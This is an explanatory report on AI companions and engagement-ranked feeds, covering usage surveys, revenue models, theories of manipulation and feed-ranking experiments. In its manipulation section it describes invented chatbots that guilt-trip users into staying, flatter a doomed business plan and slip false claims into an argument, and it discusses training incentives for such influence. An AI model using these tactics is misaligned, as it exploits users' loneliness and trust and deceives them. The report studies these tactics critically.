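# Attention capture and emotional manipulation by AI companions and engagement-optimised systems

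## AI companions, engagement-optimised systems and the people who use them

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company offers, or a user treats, as a friend, partner or confidant rather than as a tool. Some people use apps made for this purpose, but many more use ChatGPT or a similar assistant as a companion. These products compete with social media for users' time, and the companies behind them can measure how long people stay, how often they return and what keeps them engaged. A system is engagement-optimised when its makers use such measurements to decide what it shows or says next. Researchers disagree about how AI companions affect users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) describes this disagreement: some studies report that chatbots improve mood and reduce loneliness and even suicidal thoughts,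 while other researchers warn that users may become emotionally dependent and spend less time with other people.

People confided in chatbots long before anyone sold them. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's own words. It searched each sentence for a keyword and fitted the words around it into a stock reply. If a user mentioned being unhappy, for example, it replied with a question about how long they had been unhappy. When it found no keyword, it replied with a prompt to continue. Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can keep a conversation going without knowing anything about the world. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Her attachment surprised and then troubled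 him, although ELIZA's rules were fixed and the program did not adjust itself to keep her typing.

### Three kinds of system

Dedicated companion apps are the most obvious descendants. Replika, which launched in 2017, gives each user one lasting character to name, dress and talk to. Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz let the user choose from a very large stock of characters, such as an anime hero or a jealous boyfriend, and keep several conversations going at once. Many of the characters are written by other users. Each character runs on a large language model, the kind of text-predicting software that also powers ChatGPT. The model is given a description of the personality it should play and often some stored notes about the user.

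General-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini came to this role indirectly. The Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) describes how AI entered everyday life as a productivity tool, for drafting emails and summarising reports, before people began bringing it their personal troubles. Someone who has just had help with a difficult email to a sister can easily go on to talk about the sister in the same window.

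The third kind is the ranked feed, which does not converse with users. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube hold far more material than anyone could watch, so their software predicts what each person will respond to and shows that first. This report covers feeds alongside chatbots because feeds are an older and better-studied example of a product tuned on users' behaviour, and because people turn to both for some of the same reasons, including loneliness.

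### How the companies earn money

All of these businesses measure engagement and retention. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by time spent, messages sent, clicks and return visits. Retention is the share of users who are still using it a given number of days after they began. If 1,000 people install an app on 1 March and 150 of them open it on 31 March, its 30-day retention is 15%. An app can have high engagement but low retention, for instance when new users use it heavily for a weekend and never come back.

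Advertising is the business model that ties income most directly to the time people spend on a product. A feed company sells ad slots between posts, so another half-hour of scrolling gives it more slots to sell, and showing one more video costs it very little. Most large feeds make their money mainly this way. Several companion apps also carry advertisements, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in early 2026.

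Replika and Character.AI let people talk for free and charge a monthly fee for extras, and general-purpose assistants similarly sell higher usage limits and stronger models by subscription. The fee is the same whether a subscriber talks for ten minutes a day or four hours, so the company needs the subscriber to renew, and use matters as a sign that they will. In-app purchases, such as outfits for a character or credits for more messages, tie revenue more closely to use because every visit is another chance to sell something, though many visitors never buy.

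Every chatbot reply takes computing power, which adds a running cost that feeds mostly avoid. In an invented example, a subscription costs $10 a month and an hour of conversation costs the company 10 cents. A subscriber who talks for 15 minutes a day leaves the company $9.25 a month, but less than $28 in total if they cancel after three months. Someone who talks for an hour a day leaves only $7 a month, but $84 if they stay for a year. At four hours a day, the company loses $2 a month for as long as the user stays. Under a flat fee, longer use is therefore profitable up to a point, mainly because it keeps people subscribed. Beyond that point it loses the company money unless advertisements or purchases cover the cost. A large audience does not guarantee enough income either. Bot Mutiny reported in *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) that Character.AI told a bankruptcy court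 it had a "large and engaged user base" but could not generate enough cash to carry on as it was.

So companies may not all want every user to talk for as long as possible. But a young company short of revenue still has reasons to pursue engagement, because investors look at it and the data comes in within hours, whereas a year's renewals take a year to observe.

### How many people use chatbots for company

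The most detailed British figures come from Kirk and colleagues, who surveyed 2,028 UK adults in spring 2025. In the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Younger people were more likely to have done so. The odds were about 2% lower for each additional year of age, which means someone forty years older had less than half the odds. Heavy users of AI in general were eleven times as likely as others to have used it for these purposes.

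In the same survey, among people who reported some companionship use, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and 5% had used products designed for companionship. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, charts the same data and gives this base, with respondents able to select several products. About 22% of the whole sample had therefore used a general-purpose assistant for company, and fewer than 2% had used a dedicated app. The dedicated-app group was around 35 people, too few to support much of a conclusion about who they are.

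The sample may also lean towards people who are comfortable with chatbots. Kirk and colleagues matched it to the census on age, gender and race, but they recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The questionnaire was the entry point to a month-long trial of conversations with AI, so people who dislike chatbots had a reason not to take part.

A second British survey produced a similar figure, but the two are not directly comparable. Florence Enock and Helen Margetts questioned 2,000 adults in December 2025. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular users went to language models for personal and emotional support, while a quarter had conversations they considered meaningful at least occasionally. The earlier survey's 33% was a share of everyone it asked,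 including people who were not regular users. Enock and Margetts also included asking for help with decisions, which many people would not call companionship. Like the earlier survey, theirs found that only a small minority talked to characters on apps such as Replika.

The widest survey of young people, published by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital in November 2026, covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 20% of respondents in the United States, Canada and the UK used AI daily for any purpose, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Nearly half of the Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship as high in quality, but only 12% of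 the Poles did. Around 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so the typical young person who talks to a chatbot for company also has friends.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media use, surveyed a nationally representative US sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that, in this survey, 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Among teenagers, 47% used AI at least weekly in their free time, as did 26% of 9- to 12-year-olds. Those who had used it the day before had spent about an hour on it, regardless of age.

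Few of these children seem captivated by AI. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger ones said they enjoyed it "a lot", the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen medium in the survey. When asked which one platform they could not live without, 4% named ChatGPT, while 66% of the younger group and 32% of the teenagers named YouTube. Supreet Mann, who directs research at Common Sense Media, suggests that children may use AI like a search engine, without expecting to enjoy it, or may feel uneasy about using it. The first explanation probably fits much of their homework use, but it fits less well with the finding in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that most children also use chatbots when they are stressed, lonely or anxious.

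People still spend far more time on feeds than on AI. The Survey Center on American Life (2026) found that Americans aged 13 to 17 average at least 2.8 hours a day on social media, including teenagers who barely use it, whereas Common Sense Media's figure of an hour a day covers only children who had used AI the day before. In the Gallup study, 72% of respondents scrolled short-form content, and six in ten said they often or always scrolled when lonely. Those who coped with loneliness this way rated it almost exactly as helpful as others rated time spent with people. This is a real point in favour of feeds, although these ratings don't measure whether loneliness fell.

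### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between survey estimates comes from what each survey counts as companionship. A 2025 Common Sense Media report, as summarised by CHC, found that 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions at least once, a figure that journalists and researchers have widely repeated. The same report found that about one in three teenagers had used them for social interaction or relationships, including role-play, emotional support and practising conversation. So more than half of the teenagers who had used companions reported no social use. A year later, a Common Sense Media survey found that 77% of teenagers had used any AI chatbot in their free time. This is barely higher than the 2025 figure for companions, which suggests that many respondents that year were thinking of ordinary chatbots when they answered about companions.

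Wording can also lead surveys to undercount use. *Getting Closer*, from the Spark & Stitch Institute, describes research which found that the phrase "AI companion" carried a stigma for many young people, who rejected the idea of a synthetic relationship, and that "AI character" suited them better. A teenager who talks to a fictional detective every night may truthfully deny having a companion. Reporting can add to the confusion. Gault's article opens with the claim that 33% of young people "had an AI companion", but the detailed result is that 33% had used AI as one, perhaps only once.

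It is partly a coincidence that several of these surveys give figures near one third, because they covered different populations, behaviours and periods. They consistently show that a sizeable minority has tried AI for company and that far fewer use it this way every day. In Britain at least, most people who use AI for company use a general-purpose assistant.

User counts also don't show how unevenly people use these systems. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than three million ChatGPT conversations, and surveyed over 4,000 users. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). Unlike surveys, conversation logs aren't distorted by poor memory or embarrassment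 about answering, but a classifier can mistake fictional dialogue for a user's own feelings. The data concentrates on people who used ChatGPT's voice mode and dates from late 2024, so the proportions may well have changed since.

### From surveys to experiments

In the Gallup study, respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but a survey of this kind cannot show whether chatbots change the people who use them. Using a chatbot may have made these respondents lonelier, they may have turned to it because they were already lonely, or something else, such as a recent move to a new city, may have caused both.

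A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance. If a coin toss decides whether someone talks to a warm chatbot or a cool one, the two groups will include roughly equal numbers of lonely people, and any later difference too large to be luck must come from the chatbot. But trials are somewhat artificial, because volunteers use a product the researchers chose, for weeks rather than years. An average over all the volunteers can also hide a few who fared badly.

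Loneliness questionnaires can use different scales, such as 8 to 32 or 0 to 100, so trials often report results in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how much people's scores vary, and on many scales about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average. An effect of 0.2 SD would move someone from the middle of a group to above about 58% of it. That change would be hard to notice in one person but could still matter across millions.

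Percentage points are easily misread. If weekly use of AI for company rose from 8% of adults to 12%, that would be an increase of four percentage points, or 50%. Kirk and colleagues also use percentage points for ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. They would describe a chatbot with an average likeability score of 65 rather than 60 as five percentage points more likeable, even though the number of people who like it may be the same.

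## What separates manipulation from persuasion

A randomised trial can show that a message kept people on an app for ten minutes longer, but not whether it did so fairly. Philosophers usually place manipulation between two clearer kinds of influence, rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion offers someone reasons to weigh for themselves, while coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, as a robber with a gun does. Many kinds of influence fall between the two, such as flattery, nagging and sad music in a charity appeal, and people disagree about how many of them count as manipulation.

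Philosophers still disagree about what separates manipulation from persuasion. Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each published a book-length theory in 2025, and De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced two special issues in which Noggle, Cohen and four commentators debate the two theories.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influence that someone deliberately hides from the person it affects. It argues that people can take an influence they notice into account, as they would any other fact, but an influence they miss steers their decision without their say. One of its examples is a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who openly wave martinis about are tempting this person, not manipulating them. Friends who quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol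 where the person will come across them are manipulating, even though the person ends up making the better choice.

Guilt trips are the strongest counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points out that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure often work on people who know what is being done to them. Susser and colleagues answer that someone who recognises a guilt trip either cannot resist it, and so is coerced, or can resist it and has simply acted on a bad reason. This answer is not very convincing. A guest who stays late because the host sulks is hardly coerced in the way a robbery victim is, and saying that the guest acted on a bad reason leaves out what the host did.

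Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, also argues that influence can be hidden without being manipulative. A patient may not notice what a nurse does during an operation, but the nurse isn't manipulating anyone. The example is a weaker objection to Susser and colleagues, who require the manipulator to intend to hide the influence.

Some researchers who study chatbots have nevertheless built on this account. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) classifies manipulative tactics, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests a way of exposing them to users. Both focus on an objective that the user doesn't know about. This focus suits experiments, because a researcher can give a chatbot a secret goal and measure how far users' beliefs move towards it, but it could miss a chatbot that openly makes people feel guilty.

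### Trickery, pressure and bypassed reason

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), describes his early account of manipulation as trickery, along with rival accounts. On his early account, a manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, draw their attention to something irrelevant, or make them feel an emotion out of proportion to its cause. Lying does the first of these, and Iago does all three to Othello. The account doesn't easily cover a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parent gives in even though they believe nothing false and their irritation is reasonable.

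Nagging fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure too weak to be coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset him. The patient isn't convinced but agrees, to stay on good terms. Iago is a counterexample to this view, since he can manipulate Othello without pressing him to do anything, by leaving a handkerchief where it will lead him to the wrong conclusion. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

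Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, tries to explain both trickery and pressure as ways of getting people to make mistakes. Trickery leads them into mistaken beliefs or feelings, while pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement. The claim about pressure is the weak point, because Faden's patient might sensibly decide that the doctor's goodwill is worth having, and it is then hard to say what the mistake was.

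The most popular idea is that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. Taken literally, bypassing reason would cover very little besides subliminal advertising, if that worked as people imagine, because someone being guilt-tripped is still thinking about what to do. A looser reading covers far too much. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, observes that smiling at a clerk or dressing smartly for a job interview influences people without giving them reasons, and we don't normally call either manipulative. Massimo Renzo has a more careful version, also described in the encyclopedia entry, in which manipulators use a person's ability to reason to lead that person's reasoning astray. This covers both guilt trips and lies, but it still needs a view about which reasons a person ought to respond to.

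### When nobody intends it

These theories grew out of cases of human manipulators, and most of them refer to what the manipulator wants or hides. A chatbot may have no comparable state of mind, and its makers may not have planned the effect. If a company tunes a companion app to lengthen conversations, and users tend to stay when a character sounds hurt, hurt-sounding replies could become more common even though no employee wrote or asked for them.

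*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets out four criteria for manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists when influencing people would raise the system's score in training. Researchers can look for one by drawing a diagram of causes and checking whether any path from the system's output to its score runs through the user's state of mind. In the companion app, a reply that sounds hurt makes the user feel guilty, and the guilt prolongs the conversation, which raises the score because the app is scored on conversation length. The incentive to build a habit that takes weeks to form is strong if a system maximises months of use, but weak if it maximises only the next click. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it.

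Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adjusts to keep its influence. If hurt-sounding replies stop working on one user and the chatbot switches to flattery, the influence looks less like an accident. There is no agreement on how much adjustment is enough to show intent. But without the intent criterion, a harmful reply that a system tries once at random during training would count as manipulation.

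Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. A user may know that a character is software but not what its makers trained it to maximise. Carroll and colleagues offer no general rule for which of these the user must know. Asking users is unreliable because they may misunderstand the software and because the question itself can prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

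To judge whether influence harmed someone, we have to compare how they fared with how they would have fared without it. For a voter who reads the news through a ranked feed, that means deciding what they would have read and believed without the feed, which is partly a political question. But a definition that left out harm and counted all deliberate influence as manipulation would be too broad. It would include tutoring software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more, since that software is also designed to change their minds.

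Intent is the hardest criterion to apply to machines, but it is hard to apply to people too. The encyclopedia entry describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty and seem manipulative, yet Joan never consciously intends this effect. Marcia Baron similarly argues that wanting a result and being reckless about how one gets it is enough for manipulation. If they are right, a chatbot's lack of conscious intentions doesn't rule out manipulation.

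On Klenk's account, a manipulator aims to influence people effectively and doesn't care whether the method shows them good reasons. *Rethinking Manipulation*, a blog post setting out the same idea, applies it to YouTube's "watch next" feature, which optimises for a goal without any requirement to show users good reasons. The account fits software well, but it may be too broad. It could count job applicants as manipulators for wearing a good suit, since they probably don't care whether the suit is a good reason to hire them.

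### Three invented chatbots

When a user says goodnight, a companion app might reply, "Please don't leave, I need you." The plea makes the user feel bad about leaving, so it is a form of pressure, though a mild one, since the user can close the app. If the software needs nothing, the plea is also trickery, because the user's pity is misplaced. The case is harder for Susser and colleagues, who hold that manipulation must be hidden. The user can see that the plea is meant to keep them there, so on this view it is an open guilt trip and not manipulation. But they also discuss the graphic warnings on cigarette packets, which they consider open because smokers can guess why they are there. If it emerged that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings, the influence would turn out to have been hidden. A plea that a company selected because it improves retention is similar. Its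 influence could be hidden from a trusting user, who takes it for a character's feelings, but open to a cynical one, who sees a sales technique.

Next, a man tells a general-purpose assistant that he is about to put his savings into a café on a street with no passing trade, and the assistant calls the plan inspired. He is under no pressure, so trickery fits best, because he comes away with a false belief and too much confidence. But a friend with poor business sense might sincerely say the same thing, and we wouldn't call the friend a manipulator. On Noggle's early account, the friend is not one, because the test is whether the person giving the praise thinks it is mistaken. That test is little help with an assistant that may have no view of the café. Klenk's account gives a clearer answer, which researchers could check by showing the assistant good plans and bad ones. If it praises both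 equally because praise pleases users, the quality of the plan played no part in the reply.

The last chatbot announces that it will argue for a new local tax, then makes thirty factual claims, four of them false. It is open about its aim, but Susser and colleagues count nearly all deception as manipulation, because a deceived person is wrong about what is influencing them. The trickery account also counts this as manipulation if the chatbot treats truth and falsehood as interchangeable, though less clearly if the errors are honest mistakes. The chatbot applies no pressure. The listener is free to weigh each claim, as in rational persuasion, but few people can check thirty claims during a conversation. Cohen counts overloading someone with information, even relevant information, as a way of subverting their reason. On that view, the chatbot might be manipulative even if every claim were true.

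We can't settle any of these cases without knowing why the system said what it did, which the user usually can't see.

### Friends do this too

Cohen thinks that manipulation is not typically bad. He describes an ordinary morning in which someone sets the alarm clock ten minutes fast, tells a small daughter that dressing quickly will prove she is grown up, and beams at a grumpy landlord. In his view, manipulation has no sharp boundary with other kinds of influence, and it makes social life run more smoothly. Sarah Buss similarly thinks that romance may even require some manipulation. We also buy tickets to have playwrights work on our emotions.

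Politics is also full of emotional appeals. In the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement, a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and the voiceover insinuates that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle finds nothing deceptive in the advertisement's appeal to fear, though writers often cite it as classic manipulation. Nuclear war was worth fearing, and fear can help people take a real danger seriously. Calling other people's choices manipulated also risks condescension. Sarah Skwire criticised two economists for this, arguing that they saw manipulation wherever poorer consumers made choices the economists would not. Someone who spends an evening with a companion app may simply enjoy it.

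A sad goodbye from an app can be worse than one from a friend. Susser and colleagues point to what digital companies know about people, how precisely they can adapt what each person sees, and how many people they reach. Uber, for example, sent drivers who were trying to log off messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" A human dispatcher could say the same thing, but not to every driver just as they tried to stop, knowing what each had earned. A company can also run experiments that a friend can't. With a million users, it could send ten different farewells to 100,000 people each and reliably detect that one keeps 10.5% of them talking and another only 10%. Each user sees one farewell and doesn't know about the other nine. A friend who begs someone to stay usually wants their company, whereas the firm wants revenue, but a commercial motive alone is little evidence of manipulation,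 since honest shopkeepers have one too.

This answers the claim that a tactic must be harmless because friends use it. It doesn't show that everything a company does at scale is manipulation, and Susser and colleagues treat close targeting as something that makes manipulation worse rather than as part of its definition. It also doesn't show how well the tactics work. Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence on advertising and concluded that some of it is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power. The same could be true of chatbots, but we would need to measure their effects to find out.

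### A working definition

From here on, manipulation means influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it. Loneliness, guilt and a liking for approval can all be weaknesses, and so can being unable to check thirty claims at once. The influence need not be secret or consciously planned, so an open guilt trip can qualify. To exploit a weakness, the system or the company behind it must favour the influence because of its effect, so a single accident does not count. Whether the influence also does harm is a separate question. Susser and colleagues would object to including open influence, and people will disagree about which feelings are weaknesses and which are good reasons to act. Persuasion is the broader term. It means changing someone's attitude or action through communication, whether or not the means are fair, so a message can be both persuasive and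 manipulative.

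## How ranked feeds select for attention

Social media companies use software called a ranker to select the posts each user sees. The ranker favours posts because of their predicted effect on behaviour, which meets one part of the definition of manipulation above. The other part is exploiting a weakness, and whether a ranker does that depends on why people react to posts as they do.

### From a pile of posts to a sorted list

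When someone opens the app, the software first gathers candidate posts, such as recent ones from accounts they follow and ones from strangers that got responses from similar users. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely this user is to click on each post, reply to it or share it, and how long they will watch. The ranker multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has chosen, adds the results and puts the post with the highest total at the top.

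*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. In 2021, TikTok's ranker reportedly predicted watch time, likes and comments.

Suppose a ranked feed has two candidate posts for a user, a local reporter's explanation of changes to the bus routes and a video of two strangers screaming at each other over a parking space. The numbers in this example are invented.

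| | Weight | Bus routes | Parking row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of a reply | 5 | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of a share | 10 | 2% | 1% |
| Expected viewing time | 0.05 per second | 12 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Total score | | 0.95 | 1.50 |

The bus post scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.95. The parking row scores 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.50, so it goes first. If asked that evening, this user would say that the bus post was worth their time and the row wasn't, but the score doesn't include that opinion. Suppose the company added twice the probability that the user would want more posts like this one, and that this probability was 60% for the bus post and 10% for the row. The bus post would then rank first, with 2.15 to the row's 1.70. But platforms rarely learn what users think on reflection, because few people answer surveys or press a "not interested"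 button, whereas everyone who scrolls leaves a record of what they watched. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for what the company or the user wants.

The user's reaction then becomes training data. When they watch the argument to the end, the model raises its estimates for similar videos, and the feed shows more of them the next day. The bus post is too far down the list for this user to reach, so if the model's estimate for it was too low, their reaction can't correct it. The reporter may also notice that videos of arguments spread further than posts about bus routes, and start filming arguments.

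### When more use means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party host to explain how even a well-meaning platform can go wrong. A guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps, and the host sees the empty bowl and refills it. The guest may love crisps or may be hoping that someone will take them away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl. Refilling a salad bowl would be safer, because people are less likely to eat salad absent-mindedly.

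Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The user sees one item after another. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability *q* that it is still interested. While it is interested, each item gives it an average value *v*, but also costs *W*, the value of spending that time elsewhere. Once its interest has run out, further items still cost *W* and give it nothing. For anyone who opens the app, the averages are:

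expected number of items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected value of the visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the part it doesn't. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the expected value is negative.

In an example where *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, the user sees ten items on average if nothing appeals to the impulsive self, and the visit is worth 10. If *p* is 0.8, they see 14 items, but the visit is worth only 6 because they didn't want the last four. At 0.9, they see 19 items and the visit is worth 1. Just above 0.91, the value drops below zero and the user gives up the app. A company tracking session length would see it rise steadily and then drop to zero.

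The company could also have reached 19 items by offering things that hold the reflective self's interest for longer. With *q* at about 0.947 and *p* at zero, the session would be just as long, but the visit would be worth 19 rather than 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the problem they describe doesn't depend on greed. They also allow that some compelling content can be good for users. In one version of the model, items that appeal more to impulse are also more enjoyable on reflection, and engagement and value rise together at first and then diverge.

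The model's most debatable assumption is that what people want on reflection is what they really want. Someone might say they want documentaries because they feel they should, but actually enjoy arguments about parking more. The model also assumes that users foresee how much they will overindulge.

A randomised trial gives some evidence that people use social media more than they would like. About 2,000 American adults took part in 2020, and the trial covered six major platforms (Hamilton Project, 2026). Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, report that temporary payments for using social media less had effects that lasted after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. Letting people limit their own future screen time also reduced use substantially. Someone with no self-control problem would have little reason to set such limits.

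Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that social media use would fall by 31% if people had full self-control, though the figure depends on the model. Participants were also partly unaware of their self-control problems, so they were less far-sighted than the users Kleinberg and colleagues imagine. The trial didn't change how anyone's feed was ranked, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of notifications, friends or boredom.

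### What Twitter's ranker chose

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranker selects posts that users say they don't want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the ranker chose for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about its tone, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

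Tweets chosen by the ranking algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 SD. Reading them made people feel worse about those opponents by 0.17 SD. It also made people slightly happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

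Participants slightly preferred the ranker's tweets overall, by 0.06 SD, but they valued its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had already found that the ranker made people spend more time on the platform. For politics, then, the ranker does seem to have given people things they reacted to but didn't want, as the crisps example would suggest, though the gap is small.

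The researchers also rebuilt each feed from the tweets people said they wanted. The new feeds contained less anger and partisanship, mainly because they left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preference might therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it fairer to the reader's opponents.

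The audit's sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The audit captured each feed at a single moment, so it shows what the ranker selected and how people felt right after reading, but not whether those feelings lasted.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

The largest tests of lasting effects took place around the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to alter the feeds of users who had agreed to take part, and had no power to block the results.

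In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes*, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved some users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. The sample was 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, from October to December 2020 (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Users given the newest-first feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less incivility. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

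Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether echo chambers divide people. For three months they ranked all content from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics lower in the feed. Content from these sources made up 36% of what treated users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. Among 23,377 users, this had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

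Two more experiments from the same election had similar results. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut people's exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70%, with no measurable effect on attitudes, even among those who had previously seen a lot of it. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

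Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found a problem with the chronological-feed experiment. After the election, Facebook made emergency changes to its ranker to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and these changes reduced misinformation in the control group. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook. This is a good reason to doubt what it implies about misinformation under the normal ranker, but a weaker reason to doubt its null results on attitudes, since several other changes to the feed did not change attitudes either.

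### Later experiments on X

Later researchers used browser extensions to rerank feeds without a platform's permission. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged any post with at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. This lasted a week, and control groups kept their usual feeds.

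An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw less hostility felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06. In surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale and the second about five points more, but emotions did not differ significantly once the week was over.

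Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranker by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the ranker on as well as off.

Switching on the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching off the ranked feed had no significant effect on political opinions. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

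People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why turning the ranker off had so little effect, since people keep seeing the accounts they found through it. If they are right, the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook could also have missed effects that happened years earlier. But the study included only about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from others in ways that the researchers couldn't measure. The conservative lean could also reflect who was posting on X in 2023 or what its owner wanted, rather than ranking by engagement.

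The longest of these experiments covered Facebook, Reddit and X together. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives that promoted material such as constructive posts or reliable news. Over six months around the 2024 election, the alternatives, taken together, reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and people rated their experience of social media slightly worse.

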